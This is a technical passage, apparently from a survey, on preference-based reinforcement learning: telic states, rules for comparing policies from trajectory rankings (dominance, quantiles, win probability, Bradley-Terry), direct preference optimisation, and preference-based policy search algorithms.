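Suppose that a preference depends only on frequencies and that $\succeq_\circ$ is total and consistent. Write $f_{t:T}$ for the frequencies from step $t$ onward. By Theorem 32 of Colaço Carr and colleagues, a policy $\pi$ is optimal if, for every attainable history $h_t$ with $t<T$ and every action $a$,

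$$f_{t:T}(\cdot\mid D^\pi(h_t))\succeq_\circ f_{t:T}(\cdot\mid D^\pi(h_t\cdot a)).$$

The agent can compare futures without considering the past, because the frequencies for the whole run mix past and future frequencies, and the past part is the same for every action at $h_t$. By consistency, mixing the same past into two futures cannot reverse the preference between them. The policy therefore passes the one-step test and is optimal.

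The second part of the theorem is that some feature-based policy is optimal under the Markov Feature Assumption. We can construct one by working backward from the last step. At that step, the future consists of one feature–action pair, so the best choice depends only on the feature. At any earlier step, suppose the policy for later steps is already feature-based. Histories with the same feature then have the same future frequencies for each action, so we can choose the same best action for all of them.

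Colaço Carr and colleagues instead start from an arbitrary optimal policy and assume that its future frequencies are also the best available. This assumption can fail under a worst-run goal, because once the worst possible pair has occurred, all futures tie overall and an optimal policy may do anything from then on. The backward construction avoids this problem, so the theorem still holds.

### A reward on features

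If $\succeq_\circ$ also satisfies independence and continuity, we can apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to feature–action pairs instead of trajectories. The result is Theorem 33. A preference depends on frequencies through a relation that satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a reward $r(x,a)$ such that $A\succeq B$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_A\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_t\,r(X_t,A_t)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_B\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_t\,r(X_t,A_t)\right].$$

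Unlike the Markov Reward Theorem, this result does not require comparisons between runs of different lengths, so it suits a Direct Preference Process. But the designer must fix the weights in advance.

For example, suppose a robot starts with a low battery and has two steps, weighted 1 and 1/2. It can drive twice on a low battery, or it can visit a charger that works with probability 3/4 and then drive. The frequencies are as follows.

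| Plan | Low battery, drive | Low battery, charge | High battery, drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive twice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge, then drive | 1/12 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

Suppose the three pairs have rewards of 1, 0 and 6 respectively. Averaging the rewards by frequency gives 1 for driving twice and 19/12, or about 1.58, for charging first. Multiplying these averages by the total weight of 1.5 gives the ordinary expected sums of weighted rewards, 1.5 and 2.375, so the robot should charge first.

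Another designer might want above all to minimise driving on a low battery, and consider driving on a high battery only to break ties. No reward on feature–action pairs expresses this preference, because it violates continuity. But Theorem 32 still guarantees an optimal policy based on the battery level and the step number. The robot should charge first, then drive if the charger worked and charge again if it didn't.

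The reward in Theorem 33 is less tightly determined than the utility of a trajectory. For instance, if the feature includes the step number, adding 5 to every first-step reward adds the same amount to every run, so it changes no preference.

### Telic states

So far, the designer has chosen the feature map. Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest that one could derive useful features from the preferences instead, but they don't develop the idea. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, had already proposed something similar in cognitive science. They start with a goal, which they define as Bowling and colleagues do, as a preference relation over distributions of histories, and let the goal determine the states. Two distributions belong to the same state if the agent is indifferent between them. The states of a goal $g$ are therefore the classes

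$$\mathcal{S}_g=\Delta(\mathcal{H})/{\sim_g},$$

where $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ is the set of distributions over finite histories. Amir and colleagues call these classes telic states, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose.

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) trace the idea to the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group things under one concept because the things serve the same purpose. For example, someone who wants a drink will treat many different objects as cups.

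The main example is a walk to the park by any of six routes. If you only want to reach the park, all six are equally good and form one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass your favourite café and those that don't. You now need to distinguish between routes you could previously treat as the same, even though the streets have not changed.

The example groups individual routes for simplicity. If you instead prefer whichever distribution has the higher chance of passing the café, every probability from 0 to 1 has its own telic state, so there are infinitely many. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) therefore treats two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by at most a tolerance $\epsilon$. This rule doesn't produce classes because, as with nearly equal crash risks, several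 differences within the tolerance can add up to one outside it. Fixed cut-offs avoid the problem, and the paper's simulation uses them.

### Telic states as memory

A telic state is a class of distributions, whereas a feature summarises what has happened in one run. To connect the two, Amir and colleagues have the agent estimate its current telic state from its history and choose its action based on that estimate. The estimate is the class containing the distribution that makes the history so far most likely. If any distribution is allowed, this is the distribution that gives the history probability 1. The agent therefore treats two histories as the same if getting one for certain would be as good as getting the other for certain.

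This summary can discard information that the agent needs. The designer who wants the robot to use different roads is indifferent to whether it has just left by the north road or the south road. Both histories then have the same telic state, but the robot should return by the south road after the first and by the north road after the second, so the condition of Proposition 25 fails. The summary can also store too much. If more deliveries are always better, each number of deliveries so far has its own telic state, even if the best next move never depends on that number. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the summary loses information and may not be optimal.

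### Learning by reducing a divergence

A policy belongs to whichever telic state contains its induced distribution. To learn, the agent chooses a desirable telic state $S$ and changes its policy to move closer to it. Amir and colleagues measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_h P(h)\log\frac{P(h)}{Q(h)},$$

which is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are the same and otherwise positive. The telic distance from a policy $\pi$ to $S$ is the smallest value of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\pi)$ among the distributions $P$ in $S$, where $P_\pi$ is the distribution that $\pi$ induces.

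This choice comes from Sanov's theorem in probability theory. If the agent repeats its policy many times, the observed proportions of different runs may happen to look like a distribution in $S$. The chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, at a rate equal to the telic distance. Suppose that you pass the café on a quarter of your walks, and that $S$ contains the distributions with a chance of one half. The telic distance is

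$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1/4}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{3/4}\approx0.144.$$

Every ten additional walks then cut the chance that you passed the café on half of all your walks by luck to roughly a quarter of what it was. The learning rule finds the distribution in $S$ closest to the current one and adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the divergence from it.

Amir and colleagues analyze an agent that repeatedly presses one of two levers and wants a certain number of wins. The best policy presses each lever with the same frequency as in the closest distribution in the target state. They compare this to probability matching, people's habit of choosing options in proportion to how often those options win. The resemblance is loose, because probability matching doesn't depend on the target. If the levers win 80% and 40% of the time, an agent aiming for seven wins in ten should press the better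 lever 75% of the time, and one aiming for six should press it half the time. Under probability matching, both would press it two-thirds of the time.

### Rats and random walks

The 2023 paper applies telic states to data from rats. An odour indicated whether each rat should poke its nose into the left well, the right well or either one for sugar water. One well gave a larger or quicker reward than the other, and the experimenters changed this arrangement between blocks of trials without signalling the change. Amir and colleagues assumed that a rat's goal was a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small rewards, short minus long delays, and right minus left pokes. They chose the weights that gave each rat's behaviour the highest average score per trial, keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. For comparison, they did the same for simulated rats that received the same odours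 but chose at random.

The real rats had significantly larger weights on reward size and delay than the simulated ones, but not on side. They also scored higher with the fitted weights, but not with random weights. The best weights are proportional to the rat's average differences, so the method finds a goal for any behaviour with a nonzero average, which limits what the higher scores show. The results show that the rats obtained more large and quick rewards than random choices would have. They can't be evidence for telic states over rewards, because a weighted sum of this kind is itself an ordinary reward.

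The 2024 simulation is about goals that change. A walker starts at 0 and takes 30 random steps along a line, and its policy consists of the mean and standard deviation of each step. Its goal is to finish between 1 and 3 and to avoid finishing between −3 and −1. There are three telic states, depending on whether the probability of finishing in the first range is at least 0.1 higher than the probability of finishing in the second, at least 0.1 lower, or neither. The walker's default steps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each change of policy is limited to 1 bit of divergence per step.

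Amir and colleagues report that the walker can reach every telic state at first, but can't reach the desired one after the target's centre moves from 2 to 2.5. Their algorithm then adds an intermediate telic state at the limit of what the walker can reach. The walker moves to that state, adopts the new policy as its default, and can reach the desired state from there.

The printed formulas don't reproduce this result. With a mean step of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.7, the walker finishes in the moved target with probability 0.20 and in the region to avoid with probability 0.09. The difference is more than 0.1, and the change of policy requires only about 0.15 bits per step, so the desired state is still reachable. The reported intermediate policy has a mean step of 1.37, which would take the walker to about 41 on average, far beyond the target. The simulation may have used different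 settings from those in the paper. As printed, the example illustrates the method but doesn't show that the extra state was needed.

The method also changes the goal. Adding an intermediate state means that the agent prefers that state's distributions to the default ones, even if it was previously indifferent between them. This preference may help the agent progress toward the original goal, but an agent that treated it as final could stop at the intermediate state.

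### What remains conjecture

Amir and colleagues predict that agents with telic states will learn some tasks faster than agents that optimise a reward. In one such task, a rat gets food only after visiting several places in order, each within a time limit. They argue that a reward-based learner would generally need an exponentially large set of states to track every visit and interval. But if the order is fixed, the learner only needs to track which place comes next and how long ago it visited the last one. Their prediction also assumes that the rat already has a detailed representation of its goal, which would help a reward-based learner too. None of their simulations compares the two kinds of learner on such a task.

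The definition also requires indifference to be transitive, but people's choices sometimes form cycles. In 2023 Amir and colleagues suggested that people may have transitive preferences but judge options from small random samples, which would produce occasional cycles. They didn't test this explanation against data on human choices.

They cite evidence that maps of space in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, change with an animal's goals. They predict that the brain will represent the motivational side of two sequences of experience differently only if the animal prefers one to the other, though they call their predictions about the brain speculative. An ordinary reward model leads to much the same prediction, since equally preferred sequences have equal value, so confirming it would not show that the brain uses telic states.

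## From comparing trajectories to comparing distributions

People who train a learning agent rarely start with a preference relation over distributions. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person usually watches two trajectories and picks the better one, and the agent learns from many such choices. The agent then has to choose a policy, which can produce many different trajectories. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013) describes extending preferences from trajectories to policies as the key step in defining the learning problem.

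A ranking of trajectories is enough to compare policies when nothing is random. Otherwise, someone has to add a rule for comparing distributions of trajectories. One option is to prefer one policy to another only if every trajectory the first can produce is at least as good as every trajectory the second can produce. Wirth and Fürnkranz consider this too conservative. If every policy gives every action some probability, all policies can produce the same trajectories, so the rule never ranks one policy above another. Researchers therefore use less demanding rules, which can give completely conflicting rankings.

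### Nine trajectories and three policies

Suppose a person ranks nine trajectories from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), with no ties, and always answers according to this ranking. Each of three policies produces three of the trajectories with equal probability:

- $A$ produces 2, 4 or 9.
- $B$ produces 1, 6 or 8.
- $C$ produces 3, 5 or 7.

These are the columns of a 3 × 3 magic square, so each adds up to 15. The example comes from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), where it illustrates the last rule in the table.

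| Rule | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rank | 5 | 5 | 5 | Three-way tie |
| Expected cube of the rank | 267 | 243 | 165 | $A$ is best |
| Median rank | 4 | 6 | 5 | $B$ is best |
| Stochastic dominance | – | – | – | No two are comparable |
| Win probability | 5/9 against $B$ | 5/9 against $C$ | 5/9 against $A$ | Cycle |

The first two rows both use expected utility, with different utilities for the same ranking. Other utilities give other winners. The logarithm of the rank puts $C$ first, and the rank plus a bonus of 1 for trajectories ranked 6 or higher puts $B$ first. A developer using expected utility therefore needs to know how much better one trajectory is than another.

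### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to estimate the gaps is to use the inconsistency of people's answers. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory $\omega$ to trajectory $\omega'$ as

$$\Pr(\omega\text{ beats }\omega')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(\omega)-u(\omega'))/c}},$$

where $u$ is a utility and $c>0$ sets the amount of noise. With $c=1$, the better trajectory wins 73% of the time if the utilities differ by 1 and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. If $p$ is the probability that $\omega$ wins, then

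$$u(\omega)-u(\omega')=c\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A developer finds the utilities that make the collected answers most likely and then trains the agent to maximise expected utility. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the most common link between rewards and observed preferences.

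The model makes strong assumptions about how people compare trajectories. It assumes completeness, since one trajectory in any pair wins at least half the time. Drago and colleagues relax this by allowing "incomparable" as an answer. The model also assumes transitivity, since the trajectory that wins more often always has the higher utility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) considers transitivity a decisive disadvantage of such models, because people's preferences may form cycles.

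Both properties follow from the stronger property that odds multiply. If $\omega_1$ beats $\omega_2$ by 3 to 1 and $\omega_2$ beats $\omega_3$ by 2 to 1, then $\omega_1$ must beat $\omega_3$ by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Nine trajectories form 36 pairs, but eight utility differences determine all 36 probabilities. Conversely, if no answer is ever certain and odds always multiply, then each trajectory's log odds against some fixed trajectory can serve as its utility, and the Bradley-Terry formula holds. The model is therefore equivalent to these two conditions.

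Neither condition involves gambles. Independence and continuity, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms about mixtures, are needed only when the developer averages the utilities over a policy's trajectories. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that splitting the utility into a reward for each step also requires the person's judgements to have the Markov property, which they may not have if the person knows more about the state than the policy does.

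### Stochastic dominance

A more cautious developer could draw only the conclusions that the ranking supports. One distribution stochastically dominates another (to first order) if, for each rank $k$, it gives at least as high a probability of a trajectory ranked $k$ or better. For policies with three equally likely trajectories, we can check this by comparing worst with worst, middle with middle and best with best. $A$'s worst trajectory ranks above $B$'s, but its middle one ranks below $B$'s. $C$'s worst trajectory ranks above those of $A$ and $B$, but its best one ranks below theirs. So no policy dominates another.

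Dominance is closely related to expected utility. We can write the expected utility of any distribution $D$ over the nine trajectories as

$$\mathbb{E}_D[u]=u(1)+\sum_{k=2}^{9}\big(u(k)-u(k-1)\big)\Pr_D(\text{rank}\ge k).$$

If $u$ respects the ranking, each difference $u(k)-u(k-1)$ is positive, so a dominant distribution has at least as high an expected utility whatever the sizes of these differences. If neither of two distributions dominates the other, each has some rank $k$ for which it is more likely than the other to produce a trajectory of rank $k$ or above. Making $u(k)-u(k-1)$ large enough then gives that distribution the higher expected utility. Dominance therefore gives exactly the comparisons on which all utilities that respect the ranking agree.

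Dominance alone is often not enough to choose a policy. *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (Weng, 2012) treats it as a minimum requirement because it would leave too many policies undominated. The requirement does exclude some rules. Suppose one policy gives a bad result 40% of the time and a middling one 60% of the time, while another gives bad, middling and good results 39%, 30% and 31% of the time. The second dominates the first, but a rule that compared their most common results would choose the first.

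### The median and other quantiles

Comparing distributions by a quantile respects dominance and works for every pair. The $\tau$-quantile of a distribution is the lowest rank $k$ for which the probability of a trajectory ranked $k$ or worse is at least $\tau$. The median is the quantile for $\tau=\tfrac12$. Weng applies quantiles to how often a policy earns each single-step reward, for cases where the designer can rank the rewards but not measure them. The calculation is the same for ranked trajectories.

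A quantile depends only on the ranking, so replacing each rank by its cube changes nothing. But the designer has to choose $\tau$, and in the nine-trajectory example that choice decides the winner. $C$ is best if $\tau$ is below 1/3, $B$ if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and $A$ if it is above 2/3. Weng suggests 0.05 for a cautious designer who wants to maximise the reward level that the policy reaches 95% of the time. (If exactly half the probability lies at rank 3 or below and the rest at rank 5 or above, both 3 and 5 have a claim to be the median. The definition above picks 3, but Weng lets an optimistic designer pick 5.)

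A quantile can leave out a rare but terrible outcome. In the delivery robot example, the road has a 1% chance of a crash, so its median outcome is *fast*, and the median rule ranks it above the path however terrible a crash would be. Using the 5% quantile gives the same ranking. The rule ranks the path higher only if $\tau$ is 1% or less.

Quantiles also violate consistency. $B$ has a higher median than $C$. But if each policy is given a weight of 3/5 in a mixture with a distribution that produces trajectory 1 or 2 with equal chance, the median becomes 2 for the mixture with $B$ and 3 for the mixture with $C$, so the preference reverses. Weng gives a similar example, in which the better policy from a later state is the worse one from the start. He also proves that a deterministic policy with the best quantile exists for any given starting state, but that policy may not be best from every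 history.

### The probability of winning

The last rule draws one trajectory from each distribution, independently, and asks which is better. Let $X$ come from $A$ and $Y$ from $B$, and count a tie as half a win:

$$W(A,B)=\Pr(X\succ Y)+\tfrac12\Pr(X\sim Y).$$

Then $A$ is at least as good as $B$ if $W(A,B)\ge\tfrac12$. According to *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017), most approaches to preference-based reinforcement learning compare policies this way. The rule is easy to apply, because a developer can run both policies, ask someone which run is better, and repeat. It needs no utilities and suits competitive settings, where a narrow win is as good as a large one. The paper also suggests it for decisions the agent will face only a few times, for which a long-run average may not be relevant.

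With three trajectories each, any two of the policies give nine equally likely pairs:

- $A$ beats $B$ in five, because 9 beats all three of $B$'s trajectories, while 2 and 4 each beat only 1.
- $B$ beats $C$ in five, because 8 beats all three of $C$'s trajectories and 6 beats 3 and 5.
- $C$ beats $A$ in five, because 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4, while 3 beats only 2.

So the preferences over policies form a cycle, even though the person's ranking of trajectories is transitive. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* compares this to the non-transitive dice that Martin Gardner described in 1970. Whichever of the three policies the agent picks, one of the others beats it.

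The cycle arises because the opponent changes from one comparison to the next. Suppose we instead score every policy by its chance of beating one fixed distribution. Weng notes that this rule is formally the same as expected utility, with each trajectory's utility equal to its chance of beating the fixed distribution. The resulting preferences are therefore always transitive. But in the example, $C$ does best against $A$, $A$ does best against $B$, and $B$ does best against $C$, so the choice of opponent decides the winner. If the opponent is uniform over all nine trajectories, each policy wins exactly half the time, which gives the same tie as expected rank.

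Win probability also violates consistency. $A$ beats $B$ with probability 5/9, but if we mix each equally with $C$, the mixture with $A$ wins with probability

$$\tfrac14\big(\tfrac59+\tfrac49+\tfrac49+\tfrac12\big)=\tfrac{35}{72},$$

which is less than half. The relation therefore fails both conditions of the existence theorem that a complete relation can fail. And in the delivery example, the road beats the path 99% of the time, so this rule, like the median, sends the robot by road however bad a crash is.

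Work on language and image models also uses win rates. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), for example, compares two policies by drawing a response from each and averaging over prompts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that cycles can occur even when everyone who gives feedback is consistent. This can happen when they disagree with each other, as with the three customers who shared a robot. The nine-trajectory example involves only one person, and its cycle comes from the randomness of the policies.

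### Why deterministic comparisons may leave no unique winner

In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found the same problem when a true reward exists but the agent doesn't observe it. The agent only receives comparisons showing which of two trajectories has the higher total reward. The paper begins by comparing a policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise with one that always earns 0.01. The first policy earns ten times as much on average but wins only 10% of the comparisons.

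To prove that cycles can occur, Xu and colleagues use three policies:

| Policy | Possible total rewards | Mean | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 | $\pi_2$, with probability 0.52 |
| $\pi_1$ | 0.02 for certain | 0.02 | $\pi_0$, with probability 0.8 |
| $\pi_2$ | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | $\pi_1$, with probability 0.6 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a unique optimal policy may not exist if preferences over trajectories are deterministic. Here, there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a policy that beats every other policy more than half the time, but $\pi_2$ is still the unique policy with the highest expected reward.

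The comparisons can't identify it because they reveal only the order of the five possible totals. If we lower the total of 0.5 to 0.2, the order and every answer stay the same, but $\pi_0$ now has the highest mean, 0.208 against 0.12 for $\pi_2$. If we instead raise 0.02 to 0.45, $\pi_1$ is best. Since no policy dominates another, the order of the totals doesn't determine which policy to choose, and neither does win probability.

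To rule this out, Xu and colleagues assume that a policy with a higher expected reward always wins more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to its advantage. Write $v(\pi)$ for the expected reward of $\pi$. The assumption is that some constant $C_0>0$ satisfies

$$W(\pi,\pi')-\tfrac12\ \ge\ C_0\big(v(\pi)-v(\pi')\big)\quad\text{whenever } v(\pi)>v(\pi').$$

Either of two conditions is enough to make the policy with the highest expected reward also the Condorcet winner. The first is that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another, minus a half, is proportional to how much more reward it earns. Averaging over both policies' trajectories then makes the win margin proportional to the difference in expected reward. The second is that the environment is deterministic and the trajectory with the higher reward is preferred with the same probability, above a half, in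 every comparison. That probability can be 1, so the result doesn't always require noisy preferences.

Noise isn't always enough, either. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the result to mean that preferences must be noisy for a unique optimal policy to exist, but the amount of noise also matters. Suppose that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with the original rewards as utilities. With $c=0.001$, one of the two values that Xu and colleagues use in their experiments, the answers are almost deterministic and the cycle remains. With $c=1$, the other value, the probabilities are nearly linear in the reward differences, and $\pi_2$ beats $\pi_0$ 52% of the time and $\pi_1$ 57% of the time, so the best policy wins.

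The amount of noise needed depends on the size of the utility differences. In the nine-trajectory example, let the utilities be the ranks and again set $c=1$. Then $A$ beats $B$ with probability 0.503, $B$ beats $C$ with probability 0.530, and $C$ beats $A$ with probability 0.530. So the Bradley-Terry model makes preferences over trajectories transitive but can leave a cycle among policies if the developer compares them by win probability. If the developer compares them by expected utility, they tie.

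### What the answers reveal about risk

Designers who rank trajectories identically can want different policies, as the two robots with different crash penalties show. If one designer's utility is a trajectory's rank and another's is the rank cubed, their error-free answers agree on all 36 pairs. But the first designer is indifferent between the three policies, and the second prefers $A$. Deterministic comparisons of single trajectories can rule out dominated policies, but they can't settle any other choice between gambles.

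Wirth and colleagues, citing von Neumann and Morgenstern, write that a scalar utility always exists if no two trajectories are incomparable. The preferences must also be transitive. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, every pair is comparable, but no utility can represent the preferences. Even with transitivity, a ranking of finitely many trajectories guarantees only that they can be assigned numbers in the right order. The utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem depend on preferences between gambles over trajectories.

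Noisy answers contain more information than a ranking, and the Bradley-Terry model converts their frequencies into utility differences. But these frequencies may measure something other than willingness to take risks. Answers may vary because the difference between two trajectories is hard to see, or because they came from several people with different tastes. Someone who can always spot a slightly shorter route will choose it every time, which the model treats as a large gain in utility, even if that person would accept no risk to get it. Comparisons of single trajectories can't test whether the scale that fits a person's errors also fits that person's choices between gambles.

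Even if the two scales agree, a practical difficulty remains. For the designer whose break-even chance of a crash was 0.5%, the gap between *slow* and *crash* was 199 times the gap between *fast* and *slow*. If the designer prefers *fast* to *slow* in 60% of comparisons, the smaller gap is about $0.405c$. The larger one must then be about $81c$, so the designer would choose the crash by mistake about once in $10^{35}$ answers.

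No dataset can measure such a gap directly. If a thousand comparisons of *slow* with *crash* all favour *slow*, a gap of $10c$ fits almost as well as a gap of $81c$, since a gap of $10c$ would produce a thousand unanimous answers 96% of the time. But the two estimates lead to different behaviour. With a gap of $10c$, *slow* is as good as a gamble with a 3.9% chance of a crash, so the robot should take the road with its 1% risk. With a gap of $81c$, it should take the path. A developer could estimate the gap in stages by adding outcomes of intermediate badness, such as scratches and dents, but would have to assume that odds multiply along the whole chain.

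People can express some attitudes to risk when comparing single trajectories, because a trajectory includes the agent's actions as well as the result. For example, a designer may rank a fast delivery by the dangerous road below a slow delivery by the safe path, even though nothing went wrong. This ranking discourages the robot from taking the road, but like a ranking of policies, it goes out of date if someone repairs the road. Asking the designer to compare gambles with stated probabilities avoids this problem.

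### Learning a policy, a preference model or a utility

The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues sorts methods by what they learn from the comparisons. Its summary table has two entries for methods that learn a policy directly, two for methods that learn a preference model, and eleven for methods that learn a utility.

Under the survey's general definition of the problem, a policy satisfies a preference for one trajectory over another if it is more likely to produce the preferred one. For the delivery robot, a policy that takes the road three-quarters of the time gives *fast*, *slow* and *crash* probabilities of 0.7425, 0.25 and 0.0075, so it satisfies the whole ranking. A robot that always takes the path violates the ranking because it never delivers fast, and one that always takes the road violates it because it crashes more often than it delivers slowly. But an agent that maximises expected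 utility has no reason to randomise here unless the road and the path have equal expected utility. Wirth and colleagues call the condition insufficient because the difference between the two probabilities can be tiny.

One of the two direct methods uses the win-probability rule, which ranks policies by how often their trajectories win, and needs new comparisons for each pair of policies. The other keeps a probability distribution over policies and favours those whose trajectories resemble the preferred ones. It needs a measure of distance between trajectories, which can be hard to define.

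A preference model predicts which of two actions a person would prefer in a given state. The agent can count each predicted preference as a vote and take the action with the most votes. This produces a policy without assigning utilities to trajectories. However, if the predicted preferences among three actions form a cycle, the actions tie with one vote each.

The largest group of methods assigns numbers to trajectories, states or single steps, and then usually maximises an expected value. Assigning numbers lets the agent evaluate new trajectories without asking anyone. The survey lists seven loss or likelihood functions for fitting the numbers, including the sigmoid curve of the Bradley-Terry model.

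The choice of function can determine the agent's attitude to risk by accident. Several methods use a ranking support vector machine, which finds the smallest weights that put the utility of each preferred trajectory at least 1 above that of the other. Suppose that each of the nine trajectories has its own weight and that the method must satisfy every comparison. The solution then spaces the utilities exactly 1 apart, from −4 to 4, so the three policies tie, even though the person never said that the gaps were equal. Wirth and colleagues acknowledge a more general problem. It is unclear how fitting the comparisons well relates to finding a good policy, because the policy also depends on how the environment behaves.

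## Learning a policy without a reward

Fitting a utility to comparisons is usually only a step towards a policy, so a developer might try to skip it. Researchers describe many methods as working "without a reward", but the phrase can mean three different things:

- The environment supplies no reward. The agent gets comparisons instead, and the developer may still fit a reward to them.
- The developer trains no separate reward model and adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons directly.
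- Nobody assumes that a reward behind the comparisons exists.

The preference relation in a Direct Preference Process need not satisfy the axioms that a reward requires, so a learning method matches this framework only if it doesn't assume an underlying reward. One of the best-known methods for training language models without a reward model still makes that assumption.

### Direct preference optimisation

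The standard procedure for training a language model on people's comparisons has two stages. The developer first fits a utility $u$ to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. Training then maximises the expected utility of the model's responses, minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it was before this training. For a given prompt, the best policy is

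$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the utility gives

$$u(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels from the utility differences in the Bradley-Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation therefore replaces $u$ in that formula with $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and chooses the policy that makes the collected preferences most likely. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as turning the two-stage procedure into a classification problem.

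Suppose the reference policy gives two responses, $y$ and $y'$, equally often, and people prefer $y$ in three-quarters of comparisons. The best fit makes $\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi(y'))$ equal to $\ln 3$. The trained model then gives $y$ 75% of the time if $\beta=1$ and 90% of the time if $\beta=\tfrac12$.

The developer has trained no reward model, but anyone can calculate a reward from the finished policy. The method still assumes a reward, as an example with cyclic preferences shows. Suppose people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$ and $y_3$ to $y_1$, each three-quarters of the time, and the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same utility, so training leaves the reference policy unchanged. If that policy gives $y_1$ 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, a model that always answered $y_3$ would beat it 67.5%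 of the time.

### Preference-based policy iteration

An algorithm from 2012, preference-based policy iteration, needs only a partial order on trajectories, so some pairs may be incomparable. It starts with a random policy and a sample of states, and then repeats these steps:

1. In each sampled state, take two actions. For each one, simulate several runs that begin with that action and then follow the current policy.
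2. Compare the runs in pairs. If one action's runs win significantly more often, record a preference for that action in that state.
3. Train a classifier for each pair of actions to predict the better one from the state. The classifiers' votes rank all the actions.
4. Let the new policy take the top-ranked action in every state.

The developers first tried the new method on two control tasks that do have rewards, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a steep valley. The agent could choose among 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions. A competing method learned only from states in which one action was significantly better than all the others. Such states became rarer as the number of actions grew, and the competing method's success rate fell, while the new method's stayed roughly constant. This shows that pairwise comparisons waste less data. It provides little evidence about goals without a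 reward, because the comparisons came from average rewards.

The other test was a simulated cancer treatment, in which the agent chose one of four drug doses each month for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic. An earlier reward for this task needed four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a death. The developers replaced these numbers with a rule for comparing runs. A run in which the patient survived was better than one in which the patient died, and two runs in which the patient died were incomparable. If the patient survived both runs, one was at least as good as the other only if it did at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumour size.

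The algorithm trained on 1,000 simulated patients. On 200 new ones, no random mixture of the four constant doses did better than the learned policy on both toxicity and tumour size, and the learned policy had the lowest death rate. But the comparison included only constant doses and random doses, which don't depend on the patient's condition.

In this test the algorithm applies the win-probability rule to actions. That rule is neither transitive nor consistent, so the existence theorem's one-step test does not apply, and repeated improvements may not lead to an optimal policy. The algorithm also needs a simulator that can restart repeatedly from the same state.

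### Racing candidates towards the Smith set

Another approach, from 2014, searches among whole policies with an evolution strategy, which samples a few candidate policies, keeps the best ones and samples new candidates near them. The experiments sampled seven candidates at a time and kept three. To choose which to keep, the method runs every candidate many times and estimates how often its runs are preferred to those of each other candidate, whereas evolution strategies usually choose by average reward.

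Win probabilities can form cycles, so there may be no well-defined best three. The method's target is therefore the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of candidates in which every member beats every candidate outside the set. In the nine-trajectory example, $A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$ and $C$ beats $A$, so the Smith set is all three policies. Adding a fourth policy that loses to each of them does not change the set.

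To find the Smith set, the algorithm counts how many rivals each candidate beats. Suppose the Smith set contains $m$ of the $K$ candidates. Each member beats all $K-m$ candidates outside the set. A candidate outside the set loses to all $m$ members, so it beats at most $K-m-1$ others. Sorting the candidates from most wins to fewest therefore puts the whole Smith set first.

The resulting order is a total preorder, but it depends on which policies are included. $A$, $B$ and $C$ each beat one of the others, so they tie. If we add a policy that beats $B$ and $C$ but loses to $A$, then $A$ has two wins and ranks above $B$ and $C$, even though the preferences among these three have not changed.

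The algorithm keeps sampling until it can decide enough of the comparisons from its confidence intervals. If no pair is exactly evenly matched and enough runs are allowed, then with a probability set in advance, the surviving policies include the whole Smith set if there is room for it, and otherwise all belong to it. This guarantee covers a single race, not the whole search. It can also require many runs. By the standard bound for such estimates, distinguishing a win probability of 5/9 from 1/2 with 95% confidence takes about 600 runs of each policy, and the experiments allowed at most 100.

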